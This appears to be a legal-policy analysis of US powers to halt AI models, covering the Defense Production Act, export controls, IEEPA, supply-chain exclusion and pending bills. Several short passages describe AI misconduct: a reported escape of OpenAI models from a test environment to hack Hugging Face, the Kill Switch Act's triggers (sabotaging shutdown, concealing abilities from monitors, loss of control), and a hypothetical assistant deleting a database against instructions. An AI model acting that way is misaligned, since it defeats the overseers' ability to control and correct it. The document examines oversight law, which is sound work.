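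Critics also object to how the government made its decisions. The Brennan Center notes that the June 2 order gave Commerce only a consulting role in the testing process, yet Commerce acted before that process could have existed. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the resulting approvals "opaque, almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done something similar. He worries more about secret decisions, which could let a president give one political party early access to a new model and deny it to the other.

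The administration can point to section 3(c), which disclaims mandatory licensing. Conner calls the June 12 action a "stark contradiction" of that text. That is a fair political criticism, but the legal conflict is less clear. Section 3(c) provides only that "nothing in this section" authorizes licensing, and Commerce acted under an export statute instead. Another part of the order preserves federal departments' existing legal powers. The order also creates no rights that companies can enforce in court, so Anthropic couldn't have sued to enforce the disclaimer.

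Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were subject to an actual license requirement, although it formally covered only foreign users. OpenAI waited for official agreement without any known legal duty to do so, which is closer to clearance under pressure than to licensing. No public rule requires every developer to obtain approval before releasing a frontier model. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the September accord with six companies kept to self-regulation.

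Federal purchasing rules can make a voluntary review compulsory for companies that sell to the government (Tillipman, 2026, *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*).

### What is known of the unpublished framework

According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. By September, large AI companies had read it but most open-source developers had not, and a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted it published (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

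Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against the abuse of executive power, sued on September 1 to obtain the framework. Allen (2026), writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, describes the framework as covering certain models whose developers don't publish their code. If that is correct, the framework may not apply to models with published weights, which are the hardest to withdraw after release.

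On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found. Its list of them, described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), includes the framework, a seven-page document dated July 31. Another 28 records, dated from June 25 to September 17, are messages telling AI laboratories which trusted partners could use a covered model before its release. The first message is dated the day before both OpenAI's limited launch and the partial return of Mythos 5. Officials were therefore clearing early users more than five weeks before they finished the framework, and they were still doing so after OpenAI's broad launch.

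The government identified the remaining record, a seven-page draft executive order from May 24, as the one that covers its legal authority. The draft includes discussion of authorities with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, and the government withheld it as privileged. Because the draft is withheld and the published order names no statute, it is unclear which statute, if any, officials think supports the framework.

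### Why the government didn't use the Act

Four months after Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, officials who wanted two of the company's models withdrawn used export controls instead. Their choice is some evidence that they thought export controls were easier to use, but little evidence about whether they thought the Act would allow a halt.

The threat and the letter came from different departments with different aims. Hegseth wanted the Pentagon to get Claude on better terms, which is much closer to the Act's usual purpose than taking a model away from its users. Lutnick was acting on a security report and could immediately impose a license requirement with one letter. Commerce would have needed an approved defense program, a supply problem and a written plan to issue an allocation order under the existing rules. Officials in a hurry would probably have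 preferred the letter even if they were confident the Act allowed a halt.

Commerce's August order on tungsten scrap and battery material suggests the department was willing to use the Act to impose a prohibition when it wanted to keep scarce supplies in the country, but Fable 5 wasn't scarce in that way.

The best reason to think officials had doubts about the Act is that export controls suited their apparent aim poorly. An order under the Act could have covered American users directly, without a rule about foreigners. Their choice of export controls suggests they had no order under the Act ready, or didn't want to defend one. But they may not have considered the Act, and no public document shows which explanation is right.

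## How other emergency powers compare

A president who wanted a model off the market could also consider powers outside the Defense Production Act and export controls. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) covers economic threats from abroad, and the Communications Act of 1934 gives presidents wartime control over communications networks. The Commerce Department can ban technology linked to foreign adversaries, the Pentagon can exclude risky suppliers, and three safety agencies can order recalls. Most of these powers don't cover an American company selling a general-purpose model to American customers.

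### IEEPA and the foreign connection

In a declared emergency, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president prohibit transactions immediately and without a hearing. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, far more than the penalties under Title I of the Defense Production Act. The Supreme Court's tariff decision left the power to prohibit transactions intact.

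Under the U.S. Code (2000), in wording that still applies, the president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" with its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". This requirement can be easy to meet, because President Obama declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks in 2015 and his successors renewed it. If North Korean hackers were using a model to attack American hospitals, officials could probably rely on that declaration the same day. If the attackers were teenagers in Ohio, the threat would lack the required foreign source.

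The president also needs a foreign interest in the property he wants to control. The Treasury Department, which runs most IEEPA sanctions, counts an interest "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect", so a French company's subscription to an American model qualifies. The president could make a developer cut off its French customers, or all its foreign ones. But an Ohio hospital's subscription has no foreign party, so to block it the government would have to find a foreign interest in the developer itself, such as an overseas shareholder.

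Being American isn't complete protection. In 2003 a federal appeals court upheld Treasury's freeze on an American charity's assets because of the charity's links to Hamas. Hamas was itself the threat in that case, whereas a foreign pension fund that owns 2 percent of an AI company has nothing to do with attacks on hospitals. A court would probably want a closer connection.

Congress also barred presidents from using IEEPA to "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" the import or export of informational materials, "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The same bar covers personal communications that transfer nothing of value.

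These exceptions defeated the best-known attempt to use IEEPA against software. In August 2020 President Trump ordered restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. The Commerce Department planned to remove it from American app stores on September 27 and, from November 12, to stop American companies from hosting it or carrying its traffic. Judge Carl Nichols (2020), in *TikTok Inc. et al v. Trump et al*, blocked the app-store ban on the day it was to start, finding that it probably exceeded the president's authority under IEEPA, as Manire recounts in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal.

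A second judge, Wendy Beetlestone, blocked the restrictions in October because they would intrude on an "IEEPA-free zone" for information and personal communication. Jeydel and Egan (2021), in *An "IEEPA-Free Zone" for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?*, called her injunction extraordinary. Nichols issued another injunction on December 7, which the law firm Wiley described in *Another Court Loss for President’s TikTok Ban, Questions Loom About the Future*. These were all preliminary rulings by trial judges. The government's appeals ended without a decision after President Biden revoked the order in 2021.

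A chatbot's answers are mostly text, so a developer told to cut off foreign users would cite the TikTok rulings. The government has a better reply than it had in 2020, because Treasury's sanctions rules limit the exception to material that already exists when the transaction takes place. TikTok's users were sharing finished videos, but a model writes its answer only after the customer asks. Courts might not accept Treasury's limit, because Congress didn't write it into the statute. The limit also would help the government little if the order concerned published weights, which are a finished file.

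Officials have used IEEPA on the AI industry, though not to withdraw a model. A Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 bars Americans from some investments in Chinese AI developers. A year earlier, Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when one trained a large model. Both measures concern dealings with foreigners. Ball and Frazier are probably right to dismiss IEEPA for models sold to Americans, but it is a serious option for sales abroad.

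### The wartime power over communications

Section 706 of the Communications Act comes closest to a direct shutdown power. Once a president proclaims a state or threat of war involving the United States, he may close "any facility or station for wire communication", remove its equipment, or put a government department in control of it. Congress extended the section to wire communication in January 1942, weeks after Pearl Harbor. The trigger for radio stations is much broader and includes any "national emergency".

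No president has publicly used section 706 on the internet. In 2010, when critics attacked a Senate cybersecurity bill as an internet kill switch, its sponsors replied that section 706 already gave presidents broader power than their bill would.

To use this power on a model, the government would have to show that a data center is a facility for wire communication. The Communications Act defines wire communication as the sending of writing, signals, pictures and sounds by wire or cable, including the facilities, apparatus and services "incidental to such transmission". A hosted model receives questions and returns answers by cable, so the government could call the servers part of the apparatus. The company would reply that its servers are there to compute and that the transmission is incidental to the computing.

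A 2005 decision by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, helps the company. The Federal Communications Commission had required television makers to build in anti-copying technology. The court held that the commission's authority over wire and radio communication covered receiving equipment only while it took part in a transmission, not what the equipment did with a program afterward. On that reasoning, section 706 would cover a data center's cables and routers but not the chips that compute a model's answers.

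That distinction might not keep the model online, since closing the cables would cut it off too. But the closure would also cut off the data center's other customers, who can number in the thousands at a large cloud facility. The developer could then move the model to another site, so the president would have to keep closing facilities or issue an order covering the company's whole network.

Section 706's requirement of war or a threat of war is a bigger obstacle for the government. Criminals who use a model to extort hospitals don't create a threat of war. Section 706 might become relevant if a foreign military used a model to attack American power grids during a crisis, although officials would probably then focus more on the attackers' own computers.

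### The Kaspersky ban and technology from foreign adversaries

In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company, from the American market. Officials feared the Russian government could use the company to collect Americans' data or install malicious code. Kaspersky had to stop new sales on July 20. From September 29 it could no longer send updates to American customers, and other companies could no longer resell its programs or build them into their own products.

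The Kaspersky ban was not a full recall, because people who already had the software could keep using it without penalty. They still had good reason to remove it, since an antivirus program without updates soon fails to recognize new threats. A downloaded AI model will answer questions just as well a year later without updates, so a similar order would do much less to get it out of use.

Commerce acted under rules that rest on IEEPA and a 2019 executive order. The rules let the department prohibit transactions in information technology that poses an undue or unacceptable risk, if its designer, maker or supplier is owned by, controlled by, or "subject to the jurisdiction or direction of a foreign adversary." The list of adversaries includes China and Russia. The procedure is much slower than the letter that stopped Anthropic's models in June 2026. Commerce first issues a preliminary decision,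 the company has 30 days to respond, and a review can normally last up to 180 days.

These rules explicitly cover AI and could readily be applied to a Chinese model. Commerce could ban American dealings with a chatbot run from Hangzhou. It could probably also stop American cloud companies from hosting a Chinese model's published weights. The developer or its American users would then invoke IEEPA's exception for informational materials, because Commerce's authority here comes from IEEPA and is subject to its limits. Kaspersky closed its American business that summer, so courts had little occasion to decide how the exception applies to this kind of software ban.

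Commerce's rules for foreign technology suppliers would not reach a laboratory such as Anthropic or OpenAI, even if Russian hackers were using its model, because the rules depend on who made or supplied the technology. They might reach an American company that builds its product on a Chinese model's weights, since Commerce could argue that a Chinese developer had partly designed the product.

### Excluding a supplier from government systems

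The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk shows how much a government can hurt an AI company without taking its product off the market. Hegseth relied on 10 U.S.C. 3252, which covers military procurement, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems, and barred contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

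Congress passed section 3252 to deal with the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The defense secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available, and explain to congressional committees which ones he considered. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that Hegseth had not met these requirements. He had asserted that less intrusive measures would not be enough, but the record contained no discussion of alternatives. Emil Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, provided the risk assessment, although Pentagon rules assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence.

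Lin also held that Anthropic didn't fit the definition, because she read section 3252 as covering covert acts and hacking, and Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the other designation by a vote of two to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that the law requires no bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorized work, as quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*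 (2026). Anthropic answered that it had no remote kill switch. The majority considered this irrelevant because the company shapes Claude's behavior in training and the military will need each new version.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, concluding from the surrounding verbs, such as "sabotage", that "manipulate" means deliberate subversion or deceit. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

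The two rulings are largely compatible because the statutes define the risk differently, and the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. They are harder to reconcile on motive. Lin found retaliation for speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but the split between the two courts gives the judges another reason to rehear the case.

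None of this stopped Anthropic from selling Claude to the public. In February, Hegseth had tried to go further by announcing that no military contractor could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", but the government later conceded in Lin's court that no statute authorized this ban. By April, military contractors could do business with Anthropic as long as they kept its products out of Pentagon work on covered systems, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit*. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone in June, while the 2018-law designation was still in force, and the government needed a separate export order to stop it.

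Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Dean Ball, who had drafted much of the administration's AI policy, accepted that the government could remove Claude from its own supply chain but objected to what he called "the destruction of a company for its political and philosophical orientation", as quoted by Lee and colleagues.

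The D.C. Circuit's ruling concerned the Pentagon's choice of its own suppliers. The majority deferred heavily to a security judgment and accepted a hearing after the fact, so the government would want to cite the ruling in defense of a halt order. In April, when the court refused to suspend the designation, it weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military procurement during an active conflict. But a halt order would take a model away from millions of people who have no contract with the Pentagon, and a judge would have to weigh their losses too.

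The exclusion laws do cover the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's systems, which a halt order might miss. Undisputed evidence in Lin's court showed that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model once it is running there. If Anthropic obeyed an order to switch Claude off, those copies would keep working until the government removed them itself.

### What Congress wrote when it wanted recalls

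Three safety laws contain express recall powers, and each one ties the power to a particular kind of product and a particular finding.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission can order a company to stop selling a product and to repair it, replace it or refund the price. It must first offer a formal hearing and find a "substantial product hazard", which usually means a defect that creates a substantial risk of injury to the public. This can take years. The commission brought a case against a seller of small, powerful magnets in 2012 and issued its final order in 2017. If a product threatens imminent death or severe injury, the commission can go straight to a federal court.

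The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a carmaker to notify owners and fix a safety defect for free, after letting the company present its case. The agency treats driving software as part of the vehicle. In December 2023, after a federal investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars to change their driver-assistance software. Tesla sent the fix over the air, so no car had to go back to a dealer. A recall of a hosted AI model could be just as easy to carry out.

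The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the quickest of these emergency powers. If it finds a reasonable probability that a medical device would cause serious harm or death, it must order the company to stop distributing the device immediately and to tell doctors and hospitals to stop using it. The company can have an informal hearing within ten days, and the agency can then order a recall. An emergency order under the Defense Production Act to shut down a model in 24 hours would be as fast, but the Act requires neither a finding of probable harm nor a hearing.

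A general-purpose model mostly falls outside all three laws. The consumer law covers any "article" sold for use at home, at school or in recreation, and it is unclear whether a hosted chatbot is an article. Courts don't always treat such software as a service. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death, but the judge was applying ordinary liability law, not the commission's statute. The commission also deals only with death, injury and illness, so it couldn't act against a model because thieves had used it to empty bank accounts. If hackers used a model to shut down a hospital, patients could be hurt, but to act, the commission would have to treat the model's hacking ability as a defect.

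The vehicle law applies to a model only as part of a car. The medical law depends on what the maker intends the product for. A developer that sells a general assistant and doesn't market it for diagnosis probably hasn't made a medical device, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. If a supplier builds a tool for reading lung scans on top of a frontier model and the tool misses tumors, the FDA can recall the tool while the model stays available for other uses. That is sensible when one use is dangerous, but it doesn't help officials worried about the model's general abilities.

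### Which power fits which case

No existing power is well suited to a domestic model that endangers the American public. Under the Defense Production Act, the government's best option is probably a temporary order reserving the model for hospitals, banks and other defenders. An export order would stop American use only until the developer could screen out foreign users. If the danger is a physical hazard in a car or a medical device, the recall laws provide a much stronger legal basis.

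Commerce's foreign-adversary rules are the best fit for a Chinese or Russian model, especially a hosted one. They wouldn't cover a French or Canadian model, because neither country is on the foreign-adversary list. A president could use IEEPA instead, but would have to tie the model to a declared emergency and address the exception for informational materials. Neither authority would easily reach weights that Americans had already downloaded.

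Export controls fit a model that is dangerous only if it reaches foreign users, and they are strongest when the order covers the model's weights. For access to a hosted model, IEEPA may be the sounder choice, because it covers services to foreigners whether or not they count as exports of technology. But IEEPA requires an emergency with a foreign source, and using it would lead to a court dispute over the TikTok rulings. Officials who need to act quickly might still prefer to impose export controls through a letter from the Commerce Department.

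| Power | Trigger | Whom it binds | What it can order | Speed | Main limit | Use on software or AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | A national defense need | Companies under US jurisdiction | Priority for defense orders, control of supply, arguably a halt | Hours to weeks | "Allocate" may not include a ban | Threat against Anthropic, not carried out |
| Export controls | Security risk from technology going abroad or to foreign nationals | Anyone exporting or releasing it | A license requirement | Hours, by letter | Using a hosted model may not be an export | Two Anthropic models, June 2026 |
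| IEEPA | Declared emergency with a foreign source | Anyone under US jurisdiction dealing in foreign-linked property | A ban on transactions | Immediate | Foreign interest needed, informational materials exempt | TikTok, blocked by courts; investment in Chinese AI |
| Communications Act, section 706 | State or threat of war for wires, any national emergency for radio | Owners of communications facilities | Closure or government control | Immediate | Computing may not be communication | None known |
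| Commerce's foreign-adversary rules | Undue risk from an adversary's technology | Anyone dealing in it under US jurisdiction | A ban on sales, updates or use | Months | No reach over an ordinary US laboratory | Kaspersky, 2024 |
| Supply-chain exclusion | Risk of sabotage or manipulation | The Pentagon and its contractors | Removal from government systems | Days | Public sales continue | Anthropic, 2026 |
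| Recall laws | Finding of a safety defect or health hazard | Makers and sellers of covered products | An end to sales, repair, refund or recall | Days for medical devices, otherwise months or years | Most general-purpose models not covered | Tesla's driver-assistance software, 2023 |

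## The view that only a new statute can give a stable power to halt

On this view, even if a court upheld a halt order under the Act, the government couldn't rely on this power, because Congress has to keep renewing the Act, can narrow it each time, and leaves each president to decide what it is for. Ball and Frazier doubted that the Act was a stable legal basis for compulsory vetting, and their doubt applies at least as well to halting models.

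### An Act that keeps expiring

Congress has put an end date on the Act since 1950 and has reauthorized parts of it at least 53 times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Twice in the past 40 years, Congress failed to renew it in time. The first lapse lasted from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included all the fighting in the Gulf War. The second lasted from the end of September 2025 to November 12, when a government funding law, *Public Law 119-37* (U.S. Congress, 2025), revived the Act until January 30, 2026.

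In December 2025, the annual defense law moved the Act's expiry date to September 30, 2026. Congress has since moved it to December 11, the day a stopgap funding bill also expires. The House passed that bill 370 to 48 on September 1 (Edwards, 2026, *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*). On December 5, six days before the Act was due to expire, there was no public sign of a further extension.

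The first and last of these extensions lasted 79 and 72 days. A 90-day halt order wouldn't fit inside either.

During a lapse, the president can't issue new rated orders or allocation orders under Title I. The Act's termination section preserves contracts and other obligations from before the expiry date, so a supplier that had accepted a rated contract would still have to deliver. It is less clear whether the contract would keep its priority over other customers' work.

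A halt order is harder to fit into that section. The government could call the duty to stay offline an obligation under the Act, but the company never entered into it. The company could argue that it was free to restore the model once the Act expired. If Congress revived the Act six weeks later, Commerce would probably have to issue a new order. Congress could make the revival retroactive, but it couldn't criminalize what the company had lawfully done in between.

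Four sections of the Act never expire: the bar on wage and price controls, the protection from liability in section 707, the provision for voluntary agreements, and the power to block foreign takeovers. None of them lets a president take an American company's model offline. Under section 707, a company that cut off its customers under an order would keep its defense against liability after the rest of the Act lapsed, but the defense might not cover a company that stayed offline longer than it had to.

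The Act's periodic expiry is a real but limited problem. Congress has always renewed the Act eventually, and a lapse of a few weeks hurts the government only if an order is in force or an emergency arises during that time. But the prospect of a lapse does give a company under a halt order a reason to drag out the case.

### Each president's own version of national defense

Presidents have also used the Act for nearly opposite purposes. Biden used Title III to invest in clean energy. In April 2026 Trump used the same title for natural gas, after determining that transmission, processing and storage capacity were essential to national defense. By October the administration was directing money to energy projects that Republicans favored, most recently a pipeline to carry gas from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects*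 (2026). One Senate bill would add housing to the Act's definition of national defense.

These examples mostly concern subsidies, so they are weaker evidence about powers to compel. Biden's reporting duty for AI developers is a better example because it was compulsory, and Trump rescinded it within 15 months. A new president could also rescind a halt order, or extend the reasoning behind it to models his predecessor had left alone.

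A new statute wouldn't solve all of this, because a president can decline to use a power Congress gives him. But it could set in advance the conditions for using that power.

### What the pending renewal would change

The main proposal for a longer renewal is the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), or H.R. 7688, which would extend the Defense Production Act to September 30, 2031. Rep. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced it in February with two other Republicans and two Democrats. The House Financial Services Committee backed it 41 to 0 and reported it on April 15. Davidson also tried to attach it to the annual defense bill through an *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. Congress, 2026). As of mid-August, nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate.

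The Congressional Research Service describes H.R. 7688 as letting the president invoke Title I only to address a national emergency he has declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The restriction in the bill's text is narrower, because it is placed inside section 101(b), which limits control of the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. It therefore limits both the allocation power and the priorities power, but only when they are used for that kind of control.

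Under H.R. 7688, the result for a halt order would again depend on whether a hosted model is a material or a service. If Model X is a material, the president would need both the existing findings on scarcity and hardship and an emergency to order it withdrawn within 24 hours. He could declare the emergency himself the same day. The bill would also limit this kind of control to one year. He could extend it by up to 180 days by personally reporting to Congress that national defense requires it, for a maximum of about 18 months.

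None of that applies if Model X is a service. The bill doesn't change the words "any material", so the gap Congress left in 1991 would remain, and the statute would set no time limit on halting a hosted service. A company could argue that Congress can't have meant to restrict an order about copper more tightly than one that closes a service used by millions, but the text gives that argument little support.

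Three smaller changes also bear on a halt:

- The president would have to consider an order "necessary", because the bill strikes "or appropriate" from section 101(a). The judgment would still be his.
- The maximum fine for disobeying a Title I order would rise from $10,000 to $100,000.
- Agencies could waive their rules to speed up the procurement of critical technologies. This wouldn't obviously let Commerce waive its allocation rules for a halt, because a halt procures nothing.

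H.R. 7688 would largely solve the expiry problem for five years, but it doesn't define "allocate" and would not resolve the main legal doubt about a halt. The government might even claim that by renewing Title I, Congress had accepted Commerce's rule that a directive can make a company stop an activity. Courts sometimes draw that inference, but it is weak without evidence that members had the rule in mind.

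### The Hawley and Blumenthal bill

Several bills would give the government an express power instead. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on September 29, 2025. It would set up a testing program in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy such a model without complying, and violators would have to pay at least $1 million a day.

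Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the department would give the developer a report on the risks it found, but the bill sets no standard that a model must meet. A developer that had cooperated fully could release a model that performed terribly in testing. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a supportive analysis from a research institute that works on catastrophic AI risk, describes the main duty as disclosure. This is more accurate than the description in the libertarian magazine Reason (2025), which called it a requirement for "testing and approval before deployment".

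Real approval might come later, since the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, including recommendations on licensing. The testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, so a purpose-built statute can expire too.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. A year later, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

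### A kill switch for hosted models

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) comes much closer to providing a power to halt. Reps. Ted Lieu (D-Calif.) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced it on July 23, 2026, days after news that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Lieu said the government needed "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

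The Homeland Security secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- the model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- the model does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- the model conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
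- the developer or operator loses control of it, which includes the model pursuing a goal that neither intended.

The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and could range from suspending some accounts to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the weights, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The secretary would have to report the order to Congress.

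This is a power to respond, so it wouldn't have covered the government's main worry about Fable 5 in June. Amazon's researchers had shown what the model could be made to do, but nobody had reported an attack, and the bill excludes anything that happens in structured testing. The Hugging Face hack is harder to classify. It began in an internal evaluation, which suggests the bill would exclude it, but the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the models had left that environment. One of the models was also unreleased, while the bill covers companies that make the technology available to others.

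The bill mostly excludes published weights. It covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. Homeland Security would update the definitions by rule, taking account of how developers release their weights, but changing the definitions would not shut down downloaded copies. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu argued for the bill by pointing to hacks by "advanced closed-weight models".

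| | Title I today | Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | AI Kill Switch Act, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The president considers the order necessary or appropriate for defense | The developer hasn't taken part in testing; no finding of danger | Homeland Security determines that a listed incident has occurred |
| Time limit | An end date, but only under Commerce's own rules | The bar lasts until the developer complies | None |
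| Appeal | An ordinary lawsuit | No special procedure | A petition to the secretary within 48 hours; the D.C. Circuit within 60 days |
| Published weights | Possibly covered before release | Release covered, existing copies out of reach | Mostly not covered |
| Penalty | Up to $10,000 and a year in prison | At least $1 million a day | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order |

The lack of a time limit on orders is the Kill Switch Act's worst flaw, because a company that had fixed its model would still need the secretary to lift the order.

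### Proposals to block a release

Congress's approach to a power to halt AI models changed considerably in six months. In June 2026, Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were circulating a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft relied on private audits and gave no federal agency a veto over releases, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.

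By September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court, Stan (2026) explained in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The senators also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). They had published no text when the talks stalled later that month, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

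Three more detailed proposals were circulating by early December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any release of an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organizations to evaluate models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Maloy is a Republican, which made the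 draft the only bipartisan bill of the three.

MONITOR and SAFE have an advantage over the Kill Switch Act for models whose weights a company plans to publish, because both would involve officials before publication.

Other proposals would set the threshold for action much higher or much lower. Anthropic proposed a bill in October that would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage was at stake and would leave Commerce as the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. As a frontier developer, Anthropic has an interest in a high threshold and a single regulator, though neither is unreasonable. Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

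### The risk of abuse and delay

Supporters of a statute argue that voluntary commitments constrain companies only as far as the companies allow. A coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies told the Senate in a September letter that the government, "not AI companies", should set binding safety standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) posted the letter. Opponents answer that a standing power to halt models would tempt officials to use it for other purposes.

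This could happen under the Kill Switch Act, because its definition of lost control requires no deaths and no damage. Suppose a bank's coding assistant ignores an instruction and deletes a test database. A hostile secretary could say that the model had behaved contrary to instructions in a high-stakes context. Models make mistakes like this often, so he would rarely have to wait long for one. The rule that orders be proportionate should prevent a full shutdown over a database. But if he ordered one anyway, the model would stay offline while the company contested the order, because a petition to the secretary doesn't suspend it. The company would comply if a shutdown cost it $10 million a day and defiance could cost $20 million.

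The worry is reasonable, because a federal judge found in August that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. But both the retaliation and the June shutdown happened without a halt statute. The Kill Switch Act would at least require a listed incident and a report to Congress, and it would provide a route to court. It is unclear how much the court would help, because appeals would go to the D.C. Circuit, where a panel deferred heavily to the Pentagon's security judgment in September.

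The argument about delay applies more to approval systems than to emergency orders. If a 60-day review held up a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in hospital software, hospitals would go without it for two months, while attackers could use a foreign model with published weights. Early access for hospitals and other defenders would prevent much of that harm, but it would not help a small company waiting to build a harmless product on the same model. The company's loss is harder to see because nobody counts the products that arrive late.

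### Whether Congress can act in time

Another objection is that a statute would be better but may not pass before an emergency. The record so far supports this. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill was 14 months old in early December and had not become law. In September, consensus was hard to reach and Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats will then control Congress, which may help, but they would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

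Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of it would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. Its drafters seem to have anticipated this, because the bill would almost immediately give the commerce secretary the power to issue emergency halting orders.

Until Congress passes a new law, a president facing a dangerous model has only existing powers, and it would be strange not to use them because a better law might come. But the proposed bills could make the Defense Production Act harder to use. In *Youngstown*, several justices counted it against Truman that Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labor disputes. A company under a halt order would argue that members of Congress would not have proposed the Kill Switch Act if the president already had that power. Courts usually give stalled bills much less weight than a deliberate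 rejection, so a recorded vote against a halt power would hurt the government's case more than the current deadlock does.

Using the Act aggressively also carries the political risk that Senators Warren and Kim raised in February. Because the Act comes up for renewal every few months, members of Congress who object to a halt order could end the power behind it by letting the Act lapse.
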